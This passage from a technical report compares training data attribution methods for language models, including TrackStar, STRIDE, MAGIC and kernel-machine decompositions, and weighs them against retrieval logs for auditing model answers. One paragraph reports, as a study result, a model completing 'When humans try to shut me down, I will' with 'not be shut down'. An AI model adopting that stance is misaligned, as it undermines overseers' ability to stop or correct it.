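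The score is 100 if the first correct sentence is ranked first, 50 if it is ranked second, 33 if third and so on. BM25 averaged 77.8, although it doesn't use the model. TracIn averaged 53.2 and comparing the model's internal embeddings averaged 51.5, even though the researchers had tuned both methods extensively.

One reason is saturation. Once a model has learned a fact, its loss and gradient on that fact are close to zero, so the method has little to measure. In a comparison with a simpler version of TracIn, the score was about 47 for the original model and 29 for a copy that the researchers had trained further on the sentences in the benchmark.

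The benchmark also counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, without checking whether the model learned the fact from it. The main tests used a model that had never trained on the benchmark's sentences in that form, though its training data included all of Wikipedia. BM25 is good at finding sentences that state a fact, so its higher score shows that influence methods were poor at finding such sentences. They may still have been better than BM25 at finding the sentences that caused the model's predictions.

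The benchmark was also easier than a real search. *TRAK* (2023) used it to test another gradient-based method, also called TRAK. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of test with about 300 distractors, and TRAK scored 40 out of 100. When TRAK had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the paper's collection, it scored 0.1.

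### Sentences that state a fact and sentences that teach it

Chang and colleagues tested evidence and influence separately. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and developed a method called TrackStar to estimate influence. TrackStar shrinks each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for components that are large in every gradient, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long passages don't dominate. The index takes up 87 terabytes.

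The researchers traced 5,415 facts. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Score for finding passages that state the fact (out of 100) | Average rise in the answer's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.7 | 0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 63.6 | 0.54 |
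| TrackStar | 33.8 | 2.11 |

BM25 was still much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

The passages TrackStar found suggest why. The model answers Dutch when asked for the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage mentions that he was born in Amsterdam. When asked in which city Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa, but the top passage is about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. If so, the passage explains the answer better than a biography of the right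 man would, though it is no evidence that he died there. Other results look like plain errors, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertises a podcast about comics.

The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because one more training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients in the same finished model. The test also measures what a passage would teach the model now, so a biography that taught the model a fact early in training might score low because the model has little left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect something similar happens with very common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer passages stating the fact.

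TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact for larger models and later in training, so stronger models may rely more on passages that contain the fact. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and the gap may be narrower still in current models.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

A stricter test is to remove the relevant sentences and train again. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with small GPT-2-type models. For each fact a model had learned from Wikipedia, they removed every sentence that named both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on what remained.

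The first model had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts that were well covered in its training data. The second lacked 261 of them. Removing the obvious sources did not remove the other 400 or so. Some sentences may have escaped the filter, and the model may also have used other information to guess the right answer from the options.

Sindlinger and colleagues then used the 261 lost facts to test three influence methods, including TrackStar. At best, 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact, or 35 per cent with a second collection of training text. In the Wikipedia results of K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods, 66 per cent of the top sentences named only one half. Such sentences can matter, and the researchers had removed some of them too, so the methods did somewhat better than these figures suggest. But the search was easier than a real one,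 because it covered only a sample of five million sentences plus those removed for the fact.

The influence methods beat BM25 on facts in this test, but the test put BM25 at a disadvantage. It ranked sentences by how much more they favoured the right answer than a wrong one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country's name, so BM25 ignored the word "Paris". BM25 improved substantially when it could use the whole correct sentence.

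Dagli and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can predict the effects of changing the training data. They trained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and compared each method's predictions with the effects of 256 subsets of the data. For the largest model, the average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, was 0.09 for a simple word-matching method, 0.11 for LoGRA, an influence method, 0.13 for a general text embedding that doesn't use the model, and 0.17 for their own method, STRIDE. STRIDE learns small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that imitate training on different subsets, then identifies the examples that best account for the changes in an answer.

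STRIDE also produces results that are hard to judge. Given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model continued "not be shut down". STRIDE traced this to advice for government contractors on keeping their contracts going when the US government shuts down. The model may have picked up its defiant tone from that advice, but with correlations this low, the match could just as well be a mistake. A reader can't tell which from the text.

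Much better predictions are possible, but they take far more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how an answer depends on the weight given to each training example by working back through the entire training run. This method predicts the effects of random deletions almost perfectly. It also makes predictions for one specific model, whereas earlier methods predict only how models trained in the same way would behave on average. An auditor needs predictions for the specific model because a complaint concerns that model's answer. But according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which proposes a way to handle many questions together, MAGIC's calculation takes about as much computation as training the model and has to be repeated for each question.

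The size of the unit to which influence is traced also matters. Matlin and colleagues discuss an attempt to make a small model less toxic by leaving out the training documents that most influenced its toxic output. Leaving out the top 10 per cent reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most. The document scores mixed the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the experimenters traced influence to individual tokens and suppressed what the model learned from about 2 per cent of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

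### Is a trained network a sum over its examples?

The low correlations could be a problem with current methods, and a mathematical argument suggests that a better decomposition exists. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored examples and adding up the results:

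output(x) = Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here x is the new input, each xᵢ is a training example, K measures their similarity and aᵢ is the example's weight. This looks much like the calculation in kNN-LM, where each record has an exact share in each prediction. If ordinary networks work the same way, they might not need an external memory to be transparent.

The proof follows the model through training, where each step changes the weights slightly by a sum of contributions from the training examples. Multiplying the gradient of the output for x by the gradient for an example gives the effect of that example's contribution on the output for x. Adding up these products over all the steps gives K, the path kernel. The finished network's output is therefore its output before training, b, plus one term for each example. TracIn adds up similar products at a few checkpoints, and Akyürek and colleagues used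 three.

The theorem holds exactly only if the training steps are infinitely small. Domingos considered the theorem a good approximation for real networks because their steps have to be small. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, measured the error and found it significant at the step sizes used in practice. They derived an exact version for classifiers, which follows the gradient for x continuously between steps. It requires the weights from every training step, and they demonstrated it on networks far smaller than a language model.

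The weights aᵢ are also a problem. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed, so an example counts for the same amount whatever the input, but Domingos noted that in his theorem they change with x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence "difficult to interpret" and preferred to leave the sum spread out over the training steps. The kernel helped them understand the network's predictions in simple tasks, such as separating points on a circle from points inside it, but was less informative on a harder task, filling in the outlines of shapes.

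Even an exact sum wouldn't be enough to answer an auditor's questions. It has a term for every training example, which for C4 would mean 365 million terms per output, some positive and some negative. The terms also don't show what the model would have predicted if an example had been left out. Suppose a model reads two pages about Scottish money during training. The first raises the probability of "pound" from 0.3 to 0.8, and the second raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. The first page's term is then 0.5 and the second's is 0.1. But if the developers had left out the first page, the second would have changed the model more, and might have raised the probability to 0.8 by itself. Each term depends on the path that training took, which every other example helped to determine.

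### How the methods compare with retrieval

The table applies the five questions to all three kinds of trace.

| Question | Retrieval record | Text matching | Training data attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Lists the records the model received | Lists training documents with the same wording | Ranks training examples by estimated effect |
| Selection | Depends on similarity scores that are often hard to explain | Follows explicit rules about shared words | Depends on gradients or internal numbers that are hard to explain |
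| Contribution | Exact for kNN-LM's memory, otherwise needs extra runs | Not measured | Estimated, so far with low accuracy at scale |
| Counterfactual dependence | Tested by editing a record and running the model again | Not tested | Predicted, but confirmed only by retraining |
| Completeness | Leaves out what the weights supplied | Leaves out sources with different wording | Can cover all the training data, but not documents supplied later |

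Retrieval has its clearest advantage in the first and fourth rows. A retrieval log records exactly which passages the model received during the prediction, though not how it used them. The other two methods have no such record. Text matching shows that an answer resembles a document, and attribution estimates how training on a document changed the weights months earlier. An auditor can check the effect of a retrieved page by blanking it out and rerunning the model, but checking an attribution estimate requires training a model again.

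Attribution has the advantage in the last row, at least in principle, because it addresses the part of an answer that a retrieval log does not record. It can suggest why a model associates the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia, or why it treats a question about the largest supermarket as similar to a news report about Asda.

Auditing a retrieval model therefore still requires tracing its weights back to the training data. If the travel company's assistant retrieves a correct page but tells the traveller to bring euros, scoring the passages in its prompt can show that the page had little effect. Only the training data can explain where "euros" came from, or why the model didn't use the page. The retriever has weights too, and an auditor would have to trace those to learn why it ranked the Edinburgh guide above the banknote page.

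Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because both text matching and attribution require the training data. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons. OLMoTrace could work for any model whose provider holds the full training data, so a company could offer such searches without publishing the data. A travel company that builds its assistant on someone else's model can show an auditor its own guidebooks, but it has no access to the model's training data.
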